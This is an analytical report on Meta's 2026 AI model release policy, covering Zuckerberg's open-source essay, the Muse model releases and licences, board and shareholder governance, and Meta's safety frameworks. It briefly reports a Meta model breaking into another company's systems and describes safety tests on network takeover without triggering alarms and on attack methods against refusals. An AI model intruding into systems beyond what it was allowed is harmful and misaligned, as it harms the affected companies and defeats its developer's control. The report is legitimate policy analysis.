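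The lawyer example is persuasive because both sides of a lawsuit follow the same rules in front of a judge. Attackers and defenders are less evenly matched, since an attacker may need only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. Zuckerberg answered that police, armies and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.

He was less sure about biological weapons. He wrote that he had few precedents to judge the risk by, and that governments should concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and speeding up new treatments. He thought that if harmful cases began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is workable for a closed model but poor for open weights, because Meta could not recall them once the first case appeared.

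Zuckerberg also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He argued that competitors copy new ideas within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and that a policy delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models get ahead. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted American ones to beat them instead. He asked the government to ease the limits on training data that he said held American developers back.

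Those limits included any restriction on distillation, and he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had an interest in keeping distillation legal because it had trained Muse Spark with help from other companies' open models.

Most of the essay's argument does not require open weights. Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people, extra computing power sold by auction, and a private mode in which Meta could not see a user's information. Meta could provide the first two with a closed model, and perhaps all three. He said the most dangerous outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, but a company that sells access to a closed model isn't quite doing that. His only promise about open models was to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

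Open weights would still strengthen the balance of power more, because people who hold them do not depend on Meta. If individuals are meant to be able to check large institutions, including Meta, the essay makes a better case for publishing the flagship than for publishing "some" models.

### A change of emphasis since 2025

In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be careful about what it published. A year later, in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said the centralisation of power worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

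Zuckerberg's promises changed much less than his arguments. The essay and the letter were equally vague about which models Meta would open, although Meta told Axios it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

Zuckerberg explained the timing by saying that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running", which suggests that Meta had paused its open releases while it rebuilt its AI division. Alexandr Wang had said in June that biological risks influenced the decision to keep Muse Spark closed. Both explanations may be true, but Zuckerberg did not say in the essay that those risks had fallen.

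In April, before Muse Spark came out, Axios reported that Meta planned to eventually release open versions of its new models. The August release therefore carried out a plan at least four months old. Zuckerberg's essay cannot have been the origin of that plan, though his views may have influenced it.

### The critics

Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) raised the most obvious objection, that Zuckerberg warns against concentrated power in AI while running a company he controls as its founder. He held 60.8% of Meta's votes in April 2026.

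Zuckerberg had already written that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He conceded that Meta was "founder-controlled", but added that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies had extensive authority over releases.

He was right about the other chief executives. But the essay's own standard is whether anyone can check the person in charge, and Zuckerberg can replace the directors who are meant to check him.

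Jeremy Daly, writing on his own website, accused Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Daly argued that governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, regulate dangerous uses or pay for public research. He compared access through Meta to "a terminal to the king's computer". The comparison fits Meta's app and paid interface but not Glimmer, which people can run on their own computers under a licence that Meta cannot revoke. Daly's list of alternatives is a stronger point, because Zuckerberg treated most government restrictions as a step towards centralisation and said little about rules that would leave many companies competing.

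Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objected to the goal itself. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg assumed that AI agents would do what their owners wanted, so giving everyone an agent would give everyone more power. If Aguirre is right that people would lose control to such systems, distributing them widely would spread that loss of control.

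The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source" in Zuckerberg's essay, but he never mentions advertising, Meta's main source of income. The omission matters because he wants people to trust Meta's agents with their health, money and relationships, and agents that know so much about their users would be very useful to advertisers. He also does not explain how Meta would pay for free agents without advertisers.

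The essay also came at an awkward time, a few days after a Meta model had broken into another company's systems. Fortune covered the two together. Zuckerberg had argued that wide access to AI with hacking skills would make computers safer over time, citing Hugging Face's recent use of open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. The intrusion was a reminder that a developer may also fail to control its own model. Meta still published Glimmer within days.

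### Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder

Meta improved its closed models twice before it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The first improvement, Muse Spark 1.3, came on 2 September. Wang called it Meta's biggest jump in performance so far, and said it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, better at coding than GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every Chinese model then available. Constantin cautioned that such comparisons are hard to check, partly because developers can tune a model to do well on tests.

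If Wang was right, publishing 1.3 would have given the United States the world's best open-weight model, which Zuckerberg had described in his essay as a national goal. Meta said it had not decided whether to release it. In October it published the older version instead.

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October in two versions, Wonder and Wonder Full. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company called them its most capable models and offered them through the paid interface. Zuckerberg wrote that Wonder was "a much larger and more advanced class of models" than Muse Spark, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

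Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta did not say at launch whether it would publish Wonder's weights. Nine days later, Kitson reported that Meta wanted to keep Wonder proprietary, in line with Wang's statement of the company's general policy. Kitson contrasted this with a podcast interview in which Zuckerberg had suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

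Developers can pay to use Wonder, but they can also pay to use powerful closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta argues that Wonder is not secret because developers can buy access, it cannot also treat its rivals' closed models as a special danger, unless it means models those rivals have not released at all.

### Muse Spark Open

Three days after launching Wonder, Meta published Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open uses about 5% of its 816 billion parameters for each token. It accepts images, audio and video as well as text. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, nearly eight times as many as Glimmer.

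Meta said that, after extra safety training, the model met the release thresholds in the company's scaling framework, its written safety policy. It published a summary of the results on the release day but said the full evaluation report would follow. Outside experts could therefore read the full report only after Meta had released the weights. This order matters more than it would for a closed model, because Meta could not undo the release.

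Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, compared the scores that Meta published. By those scores, Muse Spark Open was far ahead of other American open-weight models. On JobBench, a test of workplace tasks for AI agents, it scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Three Chinese models beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, and GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also scored higher than Meta's model. Muse Spark Open did best on MCP-Atlas, where a model receives a task in plain language and must work out which of 220 software tools to use and in what order. It scored 89.2, higher than every rival Meta listed, including the Chinese models. Meta chose the tests, so the comparison may favor its model,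 though it did include a test on which the model lost.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Excluding it and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one. He estimated that the October releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. But he added that the Chinese models in the comparison were already months old. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and GLM-5.3 on 18 August.

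Muse Spark Open was also less capable than Meta's own closed models, 1.3 and Wonder. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it wrote, "We want everyone to have access to the best models," but it had launched those closed models three days earlier without releasing their weights.

However, Meta had sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for only ten weeks before it published the weights. Zuckerberg's essay described even a two-month lead as extremely valuable. By waiting until its paying customers had something better to buy, Meta could share a strong model and give up less revenue than it would have in August.

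### The Muse Model License

Meta also limited its commercial risk through the licence. Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open and build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months, according to Riley.

This condition gives Meta a share when cloud companies resell its model, which Zuckerberg said was the aim of Llama 2's licence. Llama 2's limit depended on how many users a company had, whereas the new one applies to reselling, and companies reach it much sooner. A hosting company with $21 million in annual revenue could have offered Llama 2 without asking Meta, but it needs an agreement with Meta to offer Muse Spark Open.

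Hosting companies are also the most likely to take customers from Meta's paid interface. Meta can ask the larger ones for a share of their income, or perhaps refuse them an agreement. A company that runs the model on its own machines for its own staff still pays nothing, so the licence protects only part of Meta's possible sales.

Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", much as Llama 3's licence required for Llama. Meta also forbids using the model for military purposes or in critical infrastructure. These bans are as hard to enforce as Llama's were, and other organisations already redistribute the files. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, provides compressed copies under the same licence.

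Wang told Bloomberg that he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open. Kitson reports that Wang welcomed this because he wanted American models to remain at the centre of open development and thought it was good for people abroad to adopt their principles. Less than a year earlier, people at Meta had reportedly complained about Chinese developers using Llama. The risk to Meta was now smaller because those developers would be learning from a model that Meta had already improved on twice.

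### Which models stay closed

Between August and October, Meta mostly opened its older or smaller models and kept its flagships closed. Glimmer was small, Muse Spark Open was ten weeks old, and Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 or Wonder. Wang's statement in October came close to making closed flagships a stated policy.

Meta does not open all its small models. It sells access to Muse Ember, its smallest Muse model, without publishing the weights. It may not open all its older models either, since it has not promised to open 1.3 or Wonder when it replaces them, and two open releases are too few to establish a schedule.

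With Llama, outside developers could expect Meta to release each new generation when it was ready. In 2026 they could expect good models from time to time but could no longer count on getting Meta's best one.

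## What did Meta's board and outside shareholders do?

No public record shows Meta's board or its outside shareholders trying to change which models the company released, but they resisted Zuckerberg on other matters. In May 2026, most outside votes supported a proposal to end his extra voting power, and later that year three directors negotiated with him for months over a new class of shares. On AI, investors worried mainly about the cost.

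### The directors and their ties to Meta

The board has had twelve members since the annual meeting of 27 May 2026. Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the proxy statement for that meeting, lists the business Meta did with the eleven independent directors or their companies.

| Director | Joined | Main position | Business with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peggy Alford | 2019 | Chief financial officer, eBay | eBay buys advertising |
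| Marc Andreessen | 2008 | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | His firm part-owned WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025 |
| John Arnold | 2024 | Co-chair, Arnold Ventures (philanthropy) | None listed |
| Patrick Collison | 2025 | Chief executive, Stripe | Stripe processes payments and buys advertising; Meta invested in a partnership in which he had a stake |
| John Elkann | 2024 | Chief executive, Exor (investment) | Stellantis, the carmaker he chairs, buys advertising |
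| Andrew Houston | 2020 | Chief executive, Dropbox | Dropbox stores data and buys advertising |
| Nancy Killefer | 2020 | Former senior partner, McKinsey | None listed |
| Robert Kimmitt | 2020 | Senior counsel, WilmerHale | The law firm works for Meta |
| Charles Songhurst | 2024 | Technology investor | None listed |
| Dana White | 2024 | Chief executive, Ultimate Fighting Championship | Sponsorship deal; buys advertising |
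| Tony Xu | 2022 | Chief executive, DoorDash | DoorDash buys advertising |

Most of these dealings are minor. Almost any large consumer company advertises on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta's legal work brought in less than 4% of WilmerHale's revenue. The largest contract was with Broadcom, a chip company run by Hock Tan, who left Meta's board at the May meeting. Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025 for components and engineering.

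Directors' personal ties to Zuckerberg may matter more. Alford was chief financial officer of his philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019, and she now chairs the committee that approves his pay and recommends directors. Xu is a friend of Zuckerberg and told the company so, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Collison and Songhurst belonged to an advisory group at Meta before they became directors. Andreessen has been a director for 18 years and texted Zuckerberg during the Class C talks of 2016.

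None of these ties gives a director an obvious stake in whether Meta publishes a model's weights. Andreessen comes closest, because his firm invests in AI start-ups, and some start-ups could build on a free model.

### The board's oversight of AI

Kimmitt, whom the independent directors chose to lead them, wrote to shareholders in April 2026 that the board had overseen Meta's AI strategy. He mentioned hiring, data centres and the development of "frontier models", the industry's term for the most advanced ones. He did not say whether Meta should publish them.

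If directors debated release policy in a committee, it was probably the risk and strategy committee, which advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The board created it in June 2025, the same month Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs. Songhurst chairs it, and the other members are Andreessen, Arnold and White. It met twice in the rest of 2025, while the new division's leaders were discussing a closed flagship model and starting to build one. The audit and privacy committee, which also oversees AI products, met five times over the same months, and the full board met eight times in all of 2025.

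Andreessen, a member of the risk and strategy committee, is a well-known advocate of open AI models. He had a reason to object when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, but nobody has reported that he did.

No known filing or news report describes the board debating, approving or opposing the release of any model. Accounts of these decisions name executives instead. Goldman's history of Llama 2 describes Zuckerberg settling an argument among his staff. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that any move to a closed model would need Zuckerberg's approval, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. In April 2026, Axios cited Wang and unnamed sources when it described the plan to mix open and closed models.

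The lack of public accounts of the board's involvement is only weak evidence that it stayed out of the decisions. Companies keep board minutes private, and Meta does not normally have to tell shareholders that its directors discussed a product. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that the board would review each release. Meta has launched several models since then, but there is no public account of such a review.

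### The privacy settlement

Shareholders who think directors have neglected their duties can sue them on the company's behalf, and Zuckerberg cannot use his votes to end such a case. Investors brought one against Zuckerberg, Andreessen and others over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025), Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 to get users' permission before sharing their data. The Commission found that Facebook had broken this agreement and fined it $5 billion in 2019.

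The investors' two main claims were that the directors had repeatedly failed to stop violations of users' privacy, and that they had improperly agreed to have the company pay the $5 billion settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

Claims of poor oversight are hard to win in Delaware. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, a director is liable only for acting in bad faith, for example by not trying to monitor legal risks or by knowingly ignoring warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the Meta case as the first with such claims to reach trial.

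The trial began on 16 July 2025 and stopped after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence, because the two sides had settled. Meta's investors had originally sought at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million, less than 3% of that. The amount stayed secret until November, when Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) reported it from court filings. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that the court had approved the deal and that insurers would pay. The money went to Meta, not to individual investors. Meta also agreed to adopt a code of conduct to help directors avoid conflicts of interest and comply with the law, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

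The case showed that shareholders could bring the directors of a founder-controlled company to trial and obtain a settlement from them. The parties settled before the judge could decide whether any director had broken the law. The case did not concern AI. The investors could point to a government order that Facebook had violated, and a shareholder who disliked a model release would need to find a similar legal duty that the directors had knowingly neglected.

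### The votes of 27 May 2026

Shareholders submitted ten proposals to the 2026 annual meeting, and all ten lost. Barchart (2026) reported that support ranged from less than 1% to about 27%. Those percentages include Zuckerberg's votes, so they are a poor measure of what other investors wanted.

Meta does not publish results by share class, but Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) contains enough figures for an estimate. The 342,307,492 Class B shares at the meeting carried 3,423,074,920 votes. Assume that their holders cast every one of those votes as the board recommended, which was against all ten proposals. Subtracting them and leaving out abstentions gives:

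outside support = votes for / (votes for + votes against − 3,423,074,920)

The proposal for one vote per share received 1,312,681,056 votes for and 3,647,675,248 against. Excluding Class B shares reduces the votes against to 224,600,328 and leaves the votes for unchanged, so 85.4% of outside votes supported the proposal.

The vote totals support the assumption. No proposal received more than about 1.35 billion votes, far below the 3.42 billion Class B votes, and few shareholders abstained. Most Class B votes must therefore have gone against every proposal. Zuckerberg held nearly all of the Class B votes and had no evident reason to split them. Other people's Class B shares could change the results by only a fraction of a percentage point.

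| Shareholder proposal | Support, all votes | Support, outside votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.5% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.4% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.9% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 33.0% |
| Report on climate commitments and AI data centres | 6.9% | 22.4% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms | 6.6% | 21.4% |
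| Assess the privacy risks of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Report on human rights checks | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Report on hiring through H-1B work visas | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first three proposals, which all concerned how shareholders govern the company. Outside shareholders would have passed them easily. The other seven would have failed even without his votes.

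The proposals were requests to the board, so Meta would not have had to act even if they had passed. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan proposed one vote per share and asked the board to phase out the extra votes over about seven years. The board replied that the existing structure lets Meta focus on the long term and that independent directors already protect other shareholders. NorthStar put outside support for the same idea at 88% in 2025, so the board has kept its position despite opposition from a large and fairly steady majority of outside votes.

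### The AI proposals

Three of the ten proposals concerned AI, but none asked Meta to publish or withhold a model.

The National Legal and Policy Center, an American campaign group, wanted an annual report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to train and run AI. In its supporting statement, the group called Meta's main AI models "somewhat open source" and argued that Meta used them to earn more from its social media business. This passage came closest to discussing release policy, but only as background to a complaint about privacy. When Meta sent the statement to shareholders on 16 April, its newest model had been closed for eight days.

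Mercy Investment Services and two other investors made the chatbot proposal. Since December 2025 Meta had been using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they saw. The investors wanted the board to oversee a published assessment of how Meta collected this information and how users could refuse. The third proposal asked how Meta would keep its climate promises while its new data centres used more electricity. In each case the board replied that Meta already disclosed enough.

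These results don't show that outside shareholders approved of Meta's AI policy. An investor may worry about data or privacy and still think another report useless. Shareholders also have to submit proposals months before a meeting, so nobody could have filed one in response to the launch of Muse Spark. They could have responded to the July 2025 reports that Meta was considering a closed model, but apparently no one did. Meta's list of the topics that more than 50 large shareholders had raised in private meetings over the previous year included AI strategy, risk and data privacy, but not the release of weights.

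Outside shareholders sometimes support proposals about Meta's products. Proxy Impact, which filed the child safety proposal, calculated that earlier ones won 53.8% of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 59.1% in 2024. Zuckerberg's votes could therefore defeat a proposal on release policy that most other investors supported, but nobody has tested this.

### The election of directors

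If we assume that every candidate received the Class B votes, the same method gives Zuckerberg 79.4% of the outside votes, Andreessen 86.9% and Elkann only 44.4%. Elkann kept his seat, and would have done so even without Zuckerberg's votes, because nobody stood against him.

The four directors with the least outside support were Elkann, Alford (56.2%), Houston (71.3%) and Xu (71.6%), who make up the committee responsible for pay, nominations and governance. This suggests that investors were unhappy about those subjects, which fits their support for an annual vote on pay. Attendance may also have hurt Elkann. He and White, who received 72.4%, were the only directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings in 2025. Meta attributed the absences to unavoidable conflicts.

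Songhurst, who chairs the risk and strategy committee, received the most support of any director, at 97.0%. If many investors were angry about Meta's AI strategy, they did not vote against the director whose committee reviews it.

### The reaction to AI spending

Investors can also express their opinion by selling their shares, as many did after Meta reported its results in late October 2025. Quarterly revenue had risen 26% to $51.2 billion, but costs had risen 32%, and Meta had spent $19.4 billion on data centres and other equipment. According to NorthStar, the share price fell after alarm over "uncontrolled AI spending", erasing $214 billion of Meta's market value. NorthStar used the episode to argue against Zuckerberg's control, but its complaint was about spending, and it did not blame the fall on Meta's plans to open or close its models.

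Meta responded by spending more. By October 2026 it expected to invest $135 billion to $140 billion that year, nearly twice as much as in 2025, and had raised the low end of that range from $130 billion. Gerut reports that Meta spent $34.9 billion on equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of that quarter's revenue. Free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion, from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

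As a result, Meta stopped buying back its own shares, which had been an important source of cash for shareholders and supported the share price. It had spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but made none in the four quarters from October 2025. At the May meeting, chief financial officer Susan Li explained that AI investment was now the highest priority for Meta's money. The company continued to pay dividends of about $1.3 billion a quarter.

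The end of the buybacks also affected Zuckerberg's control. When Meta buys back a Class A share, one vote disappears and his percentage of the votes rises slightly. Gerut notes that buybacks had helped raise that percentage from 53.7% in 2013. Without them, the shares Meta gives its employees slowly reduce his percentage, which fell from 60.8% in April 2026 to 60.6% in October.

### The new plan for nonvoting shares

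On 21 October 2026 Meta announced that it would create nonvoting Class C shares, an idea Zuckerberg had abandoned in 2017. Shareholders would receive one for each share they already held. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, pointed out that Meta could then use the nonvoting shares to buy companies, recruit AI researchers and raise cash without reducing Zuckerberg's control.

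Zuckerberg also had personal reasons to want the shares. California was about to vote on a wealth tax that could cost him billions of dollars, and he had promised much of his stock to his philanthropic organisation. If he sold Class B shares to cover either, he would lose votes.

A committee of three directors, Kimmitt, Songhurst and Xu, negotiated with Zuckerberg. The talks became tense, and at one point the members discussed resigning if they could not reach an agreement. Resignation was probably one of their stronger threats. Although Zuckerberg could have replaced them, he would have found it hard to explain why a whole committee had resigned.

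In August, Zuckerberg asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, as well as a pay package. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that the committee called this "excessive". On those terms, he could in principle have sold about 95% of his stock without losing a vote. Under the final plan, he could freely sell only a fifth of his Class C shares, or about a tenth of all his stock. For each additional Class C share he sold, he would have to give up one voting share. *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also had to stay at Meta for eight years.

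The directors won real concessions, but they did not ask the other shareholders to approve the result. On 20 October, seven companies that hold Zuckerberg's shares and together have 56.1% of the votes approved it by written consent. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) informed the other shareholders after the decision was made. In 2016 Facebook had at least held a vote at its annual meeting, though Zuckerberg was certain to win it.

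The need to finance AI only partly justifies the plan. Meta had announced it would raise $97.5 billion by selling stock, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported in *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元*. But Gerut found in a Meta filing that Meta could have raised about $700 billion with ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Meta wanted about a seventh of that, so ordinary shares could have paid for its AI plans for some time without threatening his control.

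Two union pension funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the rest of the board on 27 October. They argue that he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They consider the second threat empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026. They also dispute the committee's independence, noting that Xu gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax. These are allegations, and the committee rejected Zuckerberg's first request. A Meta spokesperson said the new shares would give the company more ways to raise money and benefit shareholders.

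As in 2017, outside shareholders have so far done better in court than in votes. The new shares were due to start trading on 19 January 2027. Meta wanted a full trial before then, but the judge scheduled an early January hearing on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. By 19 November Meta had put the shares on hold, and 金融界 reports that the court will hear the case in April 2027.

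## Did any law, licence or promise bind Meta's release policy?

No law, licence or promise in force in late 2026 could make Meta publish a model's weights. The European Union could stop a release in its own market, and California could fine some developers for breaking their own safety rules. Meta's own rules set the most specific limits on what it could give away, but the executives who applied those rules could also change them.

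### An ordinary business corporation

Meta is an ordinary Delaware business corporation. Its charter has the standard clause allowing any lawful activity and contains no commitment about AI or open source. When Facebook went public in 2012, Zuckerberg wrote that it existed to make the world "more open and connected". That mission appeared in a letter to investors, so shareholders could not enforce it in court.

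Meta's own licences cover only the models already released under them, but another developer's licence could in principle force Meta to share its work. Copyleft software licences require anyone who distributes a changed program to publish the changes. Meta used other companies' open models to help train Muse Spark, but many of Alibaba's and OpenAI's open models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

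### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit control

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In Delaware, its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so many of Meta's investors would qualify. They would rarely win, because the law protects any balance that informed directors without a personal interest choose, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

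A public purpose in Meta's charter would not have settled whether to publish Llama. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it keeps its models closed. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were good for the world, so a board could cite the same purpose for either policy. The purpose would also depend on Zuckerberg's votes, because Meta's board and a simple majority of the votes can add it to the charter or remove it.

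Control by a nonprofit changes more, because the nonprofit has no owners and can replace the company's directors, and a state attorney general can go to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. The founding charter of OpenAI, the best-known example, said in 2015 that it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable", which left the decision to its directors. Under the same nonprofit, OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and published open-weight models again in August 2025.

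OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that can halt a model's release, a protection Meta lacks. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these terms before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. A similar committee at Meta could have blocked a Llama model it thought too dangerous, but it could not have made Meta release Muse Spark openly.

### Meta's safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta published its first written rules for withholding a model, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025.

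The method starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Experts describe ways a person might use AI to cause one, and Meta calls these threat scenarios. Before adding safeguards, Meta tests how much a model would help someone carry out these scenarios. It then puts the model in one of three risk classes.

Meta replaced these rules on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the main differences.

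| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
| Main test for the two upper classes | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute to" one? |
| Critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
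| Moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |

The new test covers more models, because a model can contribute substantially to a scenario as a material factor without being the essential, controlling factor that uniquely enables it. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* had criticised the 2025 version because a model that helped with one important step towards an attack could escape some of the precautions.

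Meta weakened the stated consequences at the same time. In the earlier framework, it said that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development" and take the listed measures. Meta kept that sentence in the 2026 version but removed the promise to stop. The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, since Meta still says it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* says the update "strengthens the standards and safeguards for our most capable models". That is fair for the test and the wider list of risks, but a promise to find a mitigation leaves a company more room for argument than a promise to stop.

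### What the frameworks meant for open weights

The change from "Release" to "Deploy" matters most for open weights. Meta defines deployment to include use by its own staff, a limited release to trusted outsiders, a closed product and the publication of weights. Meta may therefore keep a model closed without breaking any rule, even if the model passes every safety test. Meta also says that it may consider other factors in its final decision, which could include commercial ones.

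The rules are stricter for a model that Meta wants to publish. For a closed model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send it requests, perhaps using tricks to get round its safeguards. For open weights, it assumes that they can also retrain the model, so its testers do some of that retraining themselves to see how dangerous the result could be. Filters and monitoring on Meta's servers count as safeguards only for a closed model, which fits Alexandr Wang's explanation of why Muse Spark stayed closed.

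Meta's tests for hacking show where the thresholds lie. It starts with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk until it has finished harder tests. This is a cautious threshold. A model with only a 13% chance of success on each attempt would reach it, because its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

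1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The harder tests include taking over a realistic company network without setting off an alarm. A model that does this reliably is high-risk, and Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that have been shown to work.

Meta's example for biological weapons is less demanding. A model above moderate risk should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known attack methods. Meta says it may set a stricter standard for riskier releases, such as publishing weights, but gives no higher figure.

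### Who applies the rules and who can change them

Under the April 2026 framework, Meta needs the approval of Wang, its chief AI officer, to launch a model. Wang and a director of alignment and risk, whom Wang supervises, put each model in a risk class and confirm any change to the framework. Meta must publish the new version with its reasons, but no regulator, shareholder or outside expert has to agree. The board's only role under the framework is general oversight of whether Meta's products comply with the law.

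The person who runs the division that builds the models therefore also decides whether they are safe enough to launch. Meta did add some checks in April, protecting employees who report breaches and promising a report on the risks of each major model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, for instance, gives the evidence for launching that model and describes how Meta reached the decision. The April rules allow such a report to follow a release as long as the report is "timely", so Meta kept to them when it published Muse Spark Open's weights before the full report.

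In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced a new independent board committee that would approve Meta's safety criteria and audit whether releases meet them (Heath, 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). Heath calls this a meaningful check but thinks the real test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest.

It isn't clear that the committee can block a release. Zuckerberg wrote that directors would "approve" the criteria and would be "reviewing" whether each release met them, but a review need not include a veto. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the committee adds a step between training a model and releasing it, although Zuckerberg warned against delaying American models by even a month.

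Two months later, Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This was the third name for the company's rules in 20 months, so the April terms may no longer be current. Meta did not mention the board in the announcement.

Zuckerberg made a similar promise to the US government at a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, where Meta and other AI companies agreed to four layers of oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), these are controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports. The agreement is voluntary, though the government was considering making it law. It would make a dangerous release harder to hide from the directors, but nobody outside Meta can enforce it.

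### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and basic information about how the model works.

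The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", as Constantin noted when Meta was deciding whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others based on their abilities. Developers of such models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Training Llama 3.1's largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a similar model would be well over the threshold.

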